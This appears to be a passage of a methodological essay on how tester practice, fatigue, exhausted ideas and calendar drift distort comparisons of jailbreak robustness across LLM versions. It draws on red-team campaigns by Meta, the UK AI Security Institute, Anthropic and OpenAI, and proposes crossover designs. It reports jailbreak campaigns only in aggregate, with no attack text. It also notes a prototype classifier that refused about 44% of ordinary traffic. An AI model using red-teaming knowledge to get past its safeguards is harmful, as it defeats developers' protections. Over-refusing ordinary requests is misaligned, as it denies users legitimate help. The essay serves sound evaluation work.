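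Professional red-teamers accumulate techniques. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the data company Scale AI, used testers most of whom had already attacked at least three leading language models. They worked from a list of tactics that the company had built up over dozens of commercial projects. Such a list lets a team improve even when none of its members does, because everyone can use a tactic that one person discovers. The study reports that successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence, but its main results do not show whether those times fell during the project. The pool of testers also changed, and the researchers acknowledge that skill may have varied within it.

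### Three phases of an attack

An older computer security paper, Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson's *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997), describes a different progression. Based on experiments in which students tried to break into a computer system, it divides attackers' work into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers get to know the system and seldom succeed. In the standard attack phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. When those methods run out, they enter the innovative attack phase, in which they have to invent new ones and successes become rare again.

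During the standard phase, the times between successful intrusions followed an exponential distribution, as they do when the average rate of success is constant. So the attackers were apparently not improving during this phase, although they had improved in order to reach it. That differs from both the power law and the exponential learning curve. (The exponential distribution of waiting times and the exponential learning curve share only a name.)

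If red-teaming works this way, the size of the practice effect depends on which phase testers have reached when the developer changes the safeguards. Beginners might spend most of their time on version 1 in the learning phase and reach version 2 ready to succeed, which would make the new safeguards look much weaker than they are. Scale AI's veterans would probably pass through the learning phase quickly, so their results might change little from one version to the next. Nobody seems to have tested the model on red-teamers, and attacks on language models may not divide neatly into known and new methods.

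### Running out of easy finds

The third phase can hide learning altogether. Suppose version 1 has 20 weak points, testers have a 5% chance of finding each one in any hour of testing, and only new finds count. Testers find an average of one weak point in the first hour. After 20 hours, about seven remain, and testers whose skill hasn't changed now find one about every three hours. To keep up the original pace, they would have to become nearly three times as likely to find each remaining weak point in a given hour.

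This exhaustion can make a useless intervention look effective. In the example, testers find about 13 weak points in the first 20 hours and would find about five more in the next 20, so new finds would drop by almost two thirds even if the developer changed nothing in between. The usual practice effect biases the comparison in the opposite direction, so the two errors could partly cancel out in a real campaign.

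Whether red-teamers appear to get better during a campaign depends on whether repeated attacks count as new successes. If they do, a tester who has found one weak point can keep using it, as Ganguli and colleagues' workers did with their templates, and the total keeps rising. Otherwise, each success makes the next one harder to get.

The second problem also arose in the experiments by Rehse and colleagues, where half of the participants earned more for replies that differed from everything the model had already produced in their group. As earlier replies accumulated, later ones tended to receive lower novelty scores even when they were equally good. The researchers had to adjust for this, for example by repeating their analysis on only the last 5%, 10% and 15% of replies. Participants paid for novelty were also significantly less successful at drawing out harassment. A developer that starts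 rewarding original attacks between two versions could therefore see fewer breaks for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

### Fatigue, boredom and distress

Red-teaming is tiring even over short periods. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, participants filled in a standard workload questionnaire after their 45-minute sessions. Effort had the highest average rating (8.4), followed by mental demand (7.0). Frustration averaged 5.8 and physical demand 4.1. Only one session ended early, because the participant asked to stop. Each person took part only once, so the study didn't measure how performance changes over days or weeks.

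Frustrated people may give up, and volunteers can quit at any time. In Crucible, 41.1% of players never solved a puzzle. Players spent a median of 42 minutes on puzzles they failed to solve, compared with 22 minutes on those they solved.

Money may keep testers trying when most attacks fail. In *IH-Challenge*, testers received base pay, and those who broke a given combination of model and task type split a bounty, usually $510. The share of tasks they broke fell from 36.2% to 11.7% against a hardened model, and to 7.1% when an output monitor was added. Yet they made more attempts per task against the two stronger systems. The researchers interpret this as greater effort, but it could also be because testers who stop after a success make more attempts when successes are rare.

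Distress from harmful material could also reduce performance, but the little evidence available suggests that good working conditions keep it low. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed the people who reviewed their red team's conversations and received 49 responses from 15 reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". The attackers generally said they enjoyed the work. But both groups had unusual freedom, since reviewers could preview and skip conversations and attackers chose their own topics. The survey was also optional, so the most distressed reviewers may not have answered. Someone who spends weeks on a fixed list of disturbing questions might react differently.

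None of these studies reports how the chance of a successful attack changes with hours worked, so the size of the fatigue effect is unknown. Its timing may matter more. A few weeks' pause while a developer rebuilds its safeguards should let tired testers recover, but judging by research on repeated tests, they would keep most of their skill. They would attack version 1 while increasingly tired and start on version 2 rested and practised, which would make the new safeguards look weaker still.

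## How far can practice distort a before-and-after comparison?

In a hypothetical worked example, novice testers' improvement with practice could completely hide the effect of an intervention that adds almost 50% to the time per break. For testers who have already achieved a hundred breaks, the same calculation gives an error of only about 3%. Both figures depend on assumptions about learning that few data on red-teamers support.

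### Four factors in one number

Suppose the same testers attack version 1 and then, after the developer has changed the safeguards, version 2. The developer divides the time per break on version 2 by the time per break on version 1. A ratio above 1 seems to show that the new version is harder to break, but the ratio is a product of at least four factors:

observed ratio = intervention × practice × fatigue and exhausted ideas × calendar drift

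Each factor is the number by which one cause, acting alone, would multiply the time per break. An intervention that makes the system twice as hard to break has a factor of 2, and a cause with no effect has a factor of 1. Practice speeds testers up, so its factor is normally below 1. Tiredness and a shortage of new ideas slow them down, so their combined factor is above 1. Calendar drift is change over time that affects all testers, practised or not, such as newly published attacks and better tools. These help attackers, so its factor is probably below 1.

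A single before-and-after comparison gives the product and nothing else. If the observed ratio is 1.36, every row of this table explains it equally well:

| Intervention | Practice | Fatigue and exhausted ideas | Calendar drift | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 2.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.36 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

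In the last row, the new safeguards have no effect. Hiring more testers would narrow the margin of error around 1.36 but would not show which row is right. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that confidence intervals account for sampling variation, not systematic mismeasurement.

Researchers in other fields know this problem well. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a text on research methods, cites a review of depression studies in which patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 10 to 15% before any treatment. A clinic that compared its patients before and after therapy would credit the therapy with that improvement too. *How to study improvement interventions* likewise says that uncontrolled before-and-after studies in health care can't separate an intervention's effect from change that was happening anyway.

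Factors beyond these four can also affect the comparison. If a judge recognises 90% of real breaks on version 1 but only 75% on version 2, the time per recorded break rises by a factor of 1.2 even if nothing else changes. Judges' accuracy does vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Changes in pay, instructions or team membership would add further factors.

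Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, which is a simplification. The value of practice depends on the version, because a tester gains nothing from knowing a weak point that the developer has fixed.

### A novice tester

The following example is illustrative. It assumes that a tester's time per break follows the power law of practice in its simplest form, with no floor and no earlier experience:

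T = 60 × N^(−0.3) minutes

Here N counts breaks, so the first break takes an hour. The tester makes breaks 1 to 10 on version 1 and breaks 11 to 20 on version 2.

The first ten breaks take an average of 39 minutes each. If the developer changed nothing, the next ten would average 26.6 minutes each, a 32% drop due to practice alone.

Now suppose the intervention makes the system twice as hard to break. This is realistic, since *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported a doubling, from 13 to 26 minutes per break, for a filter meant to block descriptions of injuries in stories. The tester in the example would then need 53 minutes per break on version 2. The developer would see a rise from 39 to 53 minutes and conclude that the system had become 1.36 times as hard to break, when the true figure is 2.

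A smaller improvement would disappear or look like a decline. Because practice multiplies the time per break by 0.68, version 2 looks stronger only if the new safeguards multiply that time by more than 1/0.68, or about 1.47. If the safeguards made the system 30% harder to break, the tester would need 34.5 minutes per break, and version 2 would look 12% weaker than version 1.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. Newell and Rosenbloom found values between 0 and 1, according to Roessingh and Hilburn (2000), in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, and 0.3 is simply a moderate choice from that range. This table repeats the calculation for other exponents:

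| Exponent | Practice factor | A true doubling appears as | Smallest improvement that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 4.38 |

At an exponent of 0.5, practice almost exactly cancels a doubling. A developer also could not safely estimate the exponent from version 1 and extrapolate. Roessingh built the law into a device for training complex skills and found that the law predicted people's later performance poorly.

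The best available measurement of people attacking chatbots implies a similar figure. In the 2020 experiment with paid workers, ten more jobs raised the odds of an unsafe reply by almost half. If successes are rare and every job takes equally long, a worker who did ten jobs on one version and then ten on the next would take about two thirds as long per break on the second. The match with the worked example is a coincidence, because jobs and breaks are different units and the example's exponent was a free choice. But the measurement suggests that a distortion of this size is plausible.

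Waiting time would reduce the distortion. Roessingh and Hilburn point out that the power law applies only to tasks that people do at their own pace. A pilot flying a standard circuit has to follow air traffic control, so practice hardly shortens the flight. Red-teamers also have to wait for the model to answer and for judges to decide. If 10 of the 60 minutes in the example were waiting time that practice could not shorten, the practice factor would be 0.76 instead of 0.68.

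Very large improvements remain visible even when testers get better with practice. In *IH-Challenge*, testers broke about a third as many tasks on the hardened model as on the original. If an intervention tripled the time per break, the novice's practice would make the time appear to have only doubled, but the developer would still correctly conclude that the new version was stronger.

### A veteran tester

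Suppose instead that the tester had made 100 breaks before the campaign began. Breaks 101 to 110 are on version 1 and breaks 111 to 120 are on version 2. With the same exponent of 0.3, the practice factor is 0.97. A true doubling appears as a 1.95-fold increase, and practice can hide only improvements below about 3%. The distortion is small because the ten breaks on version 1 add only a tenth to this tester's experience, whereas they were all the experience the novice had before version 2.

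If the law holds, novices therefore cause most of the bias. If one novice and one veteran each made ten breaks on each version, with no real change in difficulty, together they would need 129 fewer minutes for version 2 than for version 1. The novice would account for 125 of those minutes.

Data on other skills also show most of the gain coming early. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, Chinese students answered 65.6% of questions about a given musical pitch correctly at their first practice, 70.4% at their fifth and 72.7% at their thirtieth. Two thirds of the gain came by the fifth practice. The true share may be larger, since some of the later rise could reflect weaker students dropping out.

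Under an exponential learning curve, the bias would be even more concentrated in the first comparison. For example, a tester might start at 60 minutes per break, with each break reducing the excess over a 20-minute minimum by a fifth. If this tester makes ten breaks on each of four equally difficult versions, the practice factors for the three successive comparisons are 0.58, 0.92 and 0.99. The power law with an exponent of 0.3 gives 0.68, 0.86 and 0.90. The first comparison could therefore be more biased than the power law implies, but the bias would be nearly gone by the third.

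Neither curve has been shown to fit red-teamers. If every job raised the odds by the same proportion, as the analysis of the 2020 experiment assumed, an experienced tester would improve as much as a novice over ten jobs, so hiring experienced testers would not reduce the bias.

It is also unclear who counts as a veteran. Most of the people invited to the campaign in *Constitutional Classifiers* said they had attacked language models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters. They may have had little general attacking skill left to gain from practice, but they could still have been new to this system, its interface and its judging rules.

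### When veterans start learning again

A new kind of safeguard can restart learning even in an experienced tester. Speelman and Kirsner (2001), in *Predicting transfer from training performance*, ran three experiments in which people practised a task and then used the same skills in a different one. Participants were slower on the new task than their earlier learning curves predicted, especially when it was more complex. The amount of practice on the first task did not affect the size of this slowdown. Their times eventually returned to the predicted levels.

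In *Transfer of training and its effect on learning curves*, Speelman and Kirsner argue that most tasks combine several skills, each with its own history of practice. A single practice count N can't describe someone who has done one part of a task a hundred times but has never done another.

Red-teamers would be in this position if, for example, version 2 added an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's answers. The veteran in the example needs 14.8 minutes per break on version 1. Suppose getting past the filter takes another 15 minutes at first, and this extra time falls with the same exponent of 0.3. The veteran would then average 24.2 minutes per break over the first ten breaks on version 2 and 20.7 minutes over the next ten. A developer who stopped after ten breaks would report a 63% improvement over version 1, but over the next ten breaks the improvement would be 40%.

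If the developer then used those later ten breaks to test a version 3 no harder than version 2, the practice factor would be 0.86. The veteran's 0.97 applies only while the task stays the same.

People sometimes start a new learning curve even when the task hasn't changed. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 learning curves from users of the brain-training service Lumosity, each covering 500 rounds of a game. Two or three power curves usually fitted a person's results better than one. Performance dropped at 78% of the transitions between curves, but within 50 rounds the new curve had overtaken the old one in more than 80% of cases. Donner and Hardy interpret this as people switching to strategies that are worse at first but better in the long run.

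If a new safeguard forces red-teamers to switch strategies, their success rate may drop while they adapt, and a short campaign may measure only that period. The new safeguard would then look stronger than it will prove to be, which is the opposite of the usual practice effect. A longer campaign would also include the testers' recovery.

### Which way the error runs

Apart from such temporary drops, practice makes later versions look weaker than they are. Depending on the size of the true effect, a developer may underestimate an improvement, find no effect where there is one, or see a regression that did not happen. In the novice example, true improvements of 100%, 47% and 30% produce these three results, in that order.

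Even a small practice effect can change a decision that depends on a cut-off. In *Practice Effects in Mild Cognitive Impairment Increase Reversion Rates*, Sanderson-Cimino, Elman and colleagues (2022) studied 329 people with mild cognitive impairment, a risk factor for dementia, who repeated the same tests after a year. Their raw scores suggested that 80 had returned to normal, but only 57 had after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the practice effect. Among the people no longer counted as recovered who had the relevant data, about 72% had at least one biological marker of Alzheimer's disease, which supports the correction. A developer that refused to release any version with a lower time per break than the last could make a similar mistake and reject the 30% improvement above.

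Testers who tire or run out of ideas distort the comparison in the opposite direction, making later versions look stronger. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programmes that paid researchers for finding security flaws. They concluded that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Across the programmes, weekly finds fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch, so they were about 24% lower in the eighth week than in the fourth. Part of this decline occurred because researchers moved on to newer programmes.

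Finding ideas gets slower even within minutes. When people in *Default Mode and Executive Networks Areas* thought of alternative uses for household objects, the first idea took an average of 4.2 seconds and the tenth took 11.1. *To create or to recall?* offers a likely reason. In a similar task, people began mostly with ideas they remembered and later turned to new ones, which took longer. Jonsson and Olovsson's attackers reached a similar point when they ran out of known methods and had to invent their own.

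Running out of ideas can slow testers more than practice speeds them up. In the earlier example of a system with 20 weak points, exhaustion alone nearly tripled the time per new find. If practice had also multiplied that time by 0.68, it would still have risen by a factor of about 1.9 after an intervention that did nothing.

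## What do published comparisons made at different times show?

In most published comparisons, newer systems took more effort to break than older ones. Practice is unlikely to explain this, since it normally makes newer systems look weaker. It may have hidden part of the improvement. But questions, pay and publicly known attacks also changed between measurements, and some comparisons depend on only one or two breaks. Developers and testing institutes have published almost nothing about how much practice their testers had on earlier versions.

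### Llama 2

Meta's tests of Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots it released in 2023, produced a simple before-and-after figure. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Some were specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, law and misinformation. Each person worked in a subteam focused on one kind of risk or one style of attack. Meta used the conversations to train the model further and repeated the tests on new versions over several months.

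Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour would draw a forbidden response. For the version with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so time per break rose fourfold, from 33 minutes to 133. (Confusingly, Meta called the rate "robustness", although a lower rate means a more robust model.)

Meta did not publish the number of hours behind these figures, but sampling error is probably not the main problem. At these rates, 100 hours of testing before the changes would produce 180 successful prompts, and 100 hours after them would produce 45. If the prompts were independent, the true ratio between the two rates would probably lie between 2.9 and 5.5.

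Who the testers were in each round is harder to know, because Meta used various groups and did not report how many people returned. Some probably did, since Meta quotes feedback from its red team comparing early, later and latest models.

If all the testers had returned and gained as much skill as the novice in the earlier worked example, the true increase in time per break would have been nearly sixfold. If they had also run out of ideas as quickly as in the example with 20 weak points, it would have been about twofold. Both calculations still leave an improvement, but a change of testers could account for all of it. Meta's rate would have fallen with no change in the model if its best attackers had worked mainly in the early rounds.

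Meta also replayed prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and each new candidate model rejected 90% of them on average.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains a much larger difference. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks to extract answers about biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find one for the earlier system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to find one that worked about equally well on the later system.

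The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so counting broken systems would have shown no progress. In 2026, its experts found another in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The time needed to find a jailbreak does vary between systems, but Xander Davies called it "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute.

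The 10-minute and seven-hour times measured different kinds of work. On the earlier system, the experts used a publicly known attack that Davies said his team already knew, but on the later one they had to develop a new attack. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the earlier test ended in the standard attack phase and the later test reached the innovative attack phase.

The ratio therefore depends partly on when somebody published the known attack. If the institute had tested the earlier system before then, its experts might have needed hours there too. Publication could have cut the time to 10 minutes without any change in the safeguards.

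With only one time per system, even a 40-fold difference is weak statistical evidence. If breaks occur at random at a constant average rate, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two average times runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to that ratio multiplied by 39. For 420 minutes against 10, the interval is about 1.1 to 1,600. It barely excludes equal robustness and leaves the size of the difference very uncertain.

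The AI Security Institute also does not name the "two leading systems" or their developers, so it is unclear how the two are related. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which sounds like progress from one model to its successor.

The time needed to jailbreak a model can differ greatly between developers even at a single point in time. Davies said his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours for others, depending on the provider. If the two systems in the 40-fold comparison came from different developers, a tenfold difference between those developers would leave only a fourfold change to attribute to the passage of time.

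Practice probably made the later system look weaker. The same team tested both systems and had six more months of experience by the second test, although the individuals may have differed. If that experience had doubled the team's speed, the experts would have needed 14 hours without it, and the ratio would have been 84. The doubling is hypothetical, but Davies did say that attackers had developed more sophisticated methods every time defenders made progress.

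The comparison shows only that a known attack was enough to break one system and apparently not the other, and that a skilled team spent much longer on the second. Two measurements are too few to justify a figure as precise as "40-fold". The institute plausibly attributes progress of this kind to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of weaknesses.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published results from six campaigns against its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and block dangerous ones. The campaigns involved thousands of hours of work, but their rules changed repeatedly.

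In the first, the two-month campaign described earlier, nobody found a universal jailbreak of a prototype in about 4,720 hours. Of the 405 people invited, Sharma and colleagues counted only 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, and one team found a universal jailbreak. The difference between one universal jailbreak and the prototype's none could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the newer version was weaker. Even if testers found one in the prototype every 3,700 hours on average, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

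The conditions differed too. Participants in the public test faced eight questions about chemical weapons instead of ten covering a wider range of weapons. An automated grader judged their results quickly, whereas most testers of the prototype got feedback on one submission and then a single retry. There was also calendar drift, because Anthropic had just published a paper describing which kinds of strategy had scored best against the prototype.

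The public test also shows that results can change while a system stays the same. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. If each participant had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of all four finishing in the last two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. They may have become more skilled during the week. But passing eight levels takes time even at constant skill, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. If Anthropic had changed its classifiers after the fifth day, it would have seen no successes before the change and four after it, and might have blamed the change.

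Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got the system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Protected model | Serious breaks | Queries | Queries per serious break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 |
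| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 |

The last-generation system checked questions and answers separately, while the exchange classifier checks each answer together with its question. In the two-stage cascade, a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious conversations to a better one. In the production version, a simple probe of the protected model's internal activity does the first check.

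The paper gives total hours only for the production version, where testers found one serious break in 1,736 hours. They averaged about 114 queries an hour. If testers had worked at the same pace in the other campaigns, each serious break would have taken an average of about 470 hours on the last-generation system and about 1,000 hours on either the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade.

The prototype's record looks less impressive by a similar standard. Nine reports contained answers to at least seven of its ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, or about one such report per 520 hours. So the results "no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours" and "one serious break in 1,736 hours" do not show that the prototype was stronger. The comparison is still rough, because several reports may have used the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues also concluded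 that the best attackers had mainly exploited the grading system. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

For the four later systems, chance may matter more than practice. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The production version could therefore have done this well without being more robust than the last-generation system. The exchange classifier had about half as many serious breaks per query as the last-generation system, but a rough 95% interval runs from about a ninth as many to twice as many. The error in the novice tester example, a factor of 0.68, is small compared with that range.

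Some testers probably attacked more than one of these systems. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a programme that began with researchers from the previous year's campaign, though newcomers could apply. Participants tested classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later in May Anthropic moved them to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier protected these two models. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many people took part in each campaign or how many had attacked an earlier system.

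If experienced testers did return, the exchange classifier's real advantage would normally be larger than reported. But if testers began to automate their attacks between campaigns, as some Crucible players did, they could have sent many more queries for each break. That would lower the number of breaks per query and make the newer system look stronger.

Anthropic also changed the programme between the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their scoring rubrics, and stopped deducting queries from a limited credit. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, but attacks that answered fewer questions earned less than before. The rubrics made testers more efficient. The lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that answered only six questions, which would still have counted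 as serious breaks. The two systems had almost identical rates of serious breaks, but these changes could have cancelled out a real difference.

Anthropic's query totals also complicate the comparison because they include only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a rule meant to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. If a system refuses less, some genuine testers could fall below that limit and have their queries left out of the total. The system would then seem to break more often per query.

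Discovery times show a different pattern from queries. Testers reported an average of 27 hours for the four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system and 100 hours for the only one found against the exchange classifier. Serious breaks then took an average of 33 hours on the two-stage cascade, and the only one on the production version took 30 hours. Judged by these times, progress stopped after the exchange classifier. Practice could explain part of the fall from 100 hours, as could the rubrics, but the 100-hour figure comes from one person, so it is a weak starting point for any trend.

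Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production version had the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This is partly because it had only one break. If discovery times are exponentially distributed, the shortest of 13 times averages a thirteenth of the mean, while a single time averages the mean itself. A system with fewer breaks therefore tends to have a longer minimum, even if each break takes equally long to find.

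Future comparisons may be even harder. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now gives accepted testers continuing access to the classifiers on its most advanced model and pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Long-standing members can gain experience across many versions, but they earn nothing for an attack that someone has already reported. Testers would then become more practiced over time as they ran out of unreported attacks, with no gap between campaigns to separate one comparison from the next.

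### Snapshots before release

Some developers let outside testers attack several versions of a model before its release. OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The company describes their work in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models.

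In August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI began recruiting experts to test it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that they had access to early versions and to later ones with safeguards still in development. They had plenty of time to learn, but their work was qualitative. They looked for problems and gave feedback, so the exercise produced no break rate that practice could distort.

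Practice could still have affected what the experts found. Someone who had attacked an early version would know which weaknesses to check in the next one. The absence of those weaknesses would be good evidence of a repair, but a lack of new ones would mean less if the expert had spent most of the time checking old ones. The report also acknowledges that the choice of red-teamers introduced biases and probably influenced what they tested.

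External testers also received successive snapshots of GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists them by name. Comparing such lists across models would show who returned, but not how long each person had spent on any version.

### Comparisons from 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI described its new model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases this on several kinds of evidence, including offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, and automated attackers. The overview does not report the human results separately or give the testers' hours or experience. Practice could have affected the human results, but there are no figures for estimating how much.

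OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in one set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra 91.5%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly fivefold. If both models faced the same stored attacks, then, as with Microsoft's figure for Phi-3, practice cannot distort the result, but the result leaves out new attacks.

The UK institute gave the clearest warning against comparing times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes the institute's interim findings on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute's red-teamers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

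The institute wrote that this time and effort did not measure the safeguards' relative robustness and were not directly comparable with its other tests. Its red-teamers had to adapt their methods to long tasks that the model carries out with software tools, so they spent some of the two days learning a new kind of testing. Speelman and Kirsner's participants similarly slowed down when they had to apply familiar skills to a new task. If the team tested a second model in the same way, it could reuse the adapted methods, and that alone might make the second model look weaker.

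Different testers also got very different results from Fable 5's safeguards. A public bounty attracted about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The bounty produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. By the earlier calculation, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out only a true average below about 330 hours per universal jailbreak. The bounty hunters attacked similar safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so their results are not directly comparable with the institute's. But an unnamed partner tested Fable 5's final launch version and found that the model did not comply with any single-turn requests related to cyberattacks, while the institute's experts got answers to such requests within hours.

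If a developer had had that partner test one version and the institute test the next, the second version would have looked far weaker even with identical safeguards. A gap this large between teams could easily exceed the effect of a few weeks' practice within one team.

The definition of a break can also change between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. But unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. A prompt that obtained such help would have counted as a break in June and as ordinary use in September, so a lower break rate would not by itself show that the safeguards had become harder to get past.

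## Does randomising the order of versions remove the practice effect?

Randomising the order removes the practice effect if attacking either version first helps testers equally on the other. If testers learn more from one order than the other, some error remains, but it is probably smaller than in an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Randomising also requires both versions to exist before testing begins, so a developer that uses successful attacks on version 1 to build version 2 cannot randomise the first round of testing.

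### The two-version crossover

In a crossover design, every tester attacks both the older version (A) and the newer one (B), but not all in the same order. The developer randomly assigns half the testers to attack A and then B, while the other half attack B and then A over the same weeks. According to *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024), this two-group arrangement is the most common crossover design.

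The novice from the earlier worked example needs 39 minutes per break on A. Suppose B is truly twice as hard, so a novice who starts on B needs 78 minutes. Practice in the first session multiplies the time per break in the second by 0.68.

| Order | First session | Second session | Time on B ÷ time on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 39 minutes | B: 53 minutes | 1.36 |
| B, then A | B: 78 minutes | A: 26.5 minutes | 2.94 |

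The top row is the usual before-and-after comparison. In the bottom row, practice speeds up the attacks on A instead of B, so B looks stronger than it is. The geometric mean of the two ratios, √(1.36 × 2.94), is 2, the true ratio.

Logarithms show why this works. If τ is the true ratio and p is the practice factor, then

log(ratio when A comes first) = log τ + log p

log(ratio when B comes first) = log τ − log p

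Adding the two lines and halving the result gives log τ, whatever the value of p. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the testers' learning curve, which nobody has measured well. An ordinary average of the two ratios would give 2.15, which is too high, because practice changes times by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. For attack success rates, the same method works with the log odds if practice multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders.

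Tiredness and calendar drift cancel in the same way if they affect both groups equally. *Crossover trials*, a statistics textbook chapter, gives the example of a trial of two headache drugs in which the weather changes between the two periods. If every patient took drug A first, the researchers could not separate the effect of the weather from that of the drug.

Comparing testers with themselves also removes differences in ability. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory be as precise as a separate-groups trial with twice as many people, and the advantage grows if each person's two results are similar. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues, in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, measure this similarity with a correlation, r, and note that few software engineering researchers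 report it. If results vary equally in both sessions, the crossover's variance is (1 − r)/2 times that of a separate-groups trial with the same number of people, or 15% of it when r = 0.7.

A developer could miss a difference between versions if the analysis ignores that the same people tested both, and in what order, as an experiment in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* shows. Vegas, Apa and Juristo had 22 students each use two testing techniques, in randomised order, to look for faults in programs. When they deliberately analysed the results as if different people had used each technique, they found no significant difference (p = 0.27). When they used a model that accounted for the repeated measurements, the session and the order, they found a significant difference (p = 0.04), with the techniques detecting about 56% and 47% of the faults.

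A red-teamer who never breaks one of the versions has no ratio to average, and most people in Anthropic's campaigns found no serious break. The developer can instead divide each group's total hours by its total breaks, but then a few strong testers may largely determine the result.

### Three or more versions

With more versions, developers can use a Latin square, a grid in which every version appears once in each row and once in each column. Each row is one tester's order, and each column is a position in that order. Every version then comes first, second, third and so on equally often, so a learning curve of any shape cancels out when versions are compared, if the curve is the same for all of them.

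The simplest Latin square shifts the order by one place for each successive tester. The table compares it with a Williams design, named after the statistician who described how to construct such squares in 1949.

| Tester | Shifted order | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In the shifted order, three of the four testers attack A immediately before B. If A and B share a weak point, these testers will already know it when they attack B, and B will look weaker than it should. *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research* (Richardson, 2018) makes the same criticism of an old experiment on colour perception, where red nearly always came before blue. In the Williams design, each version comes immediately after every other version exactly once.

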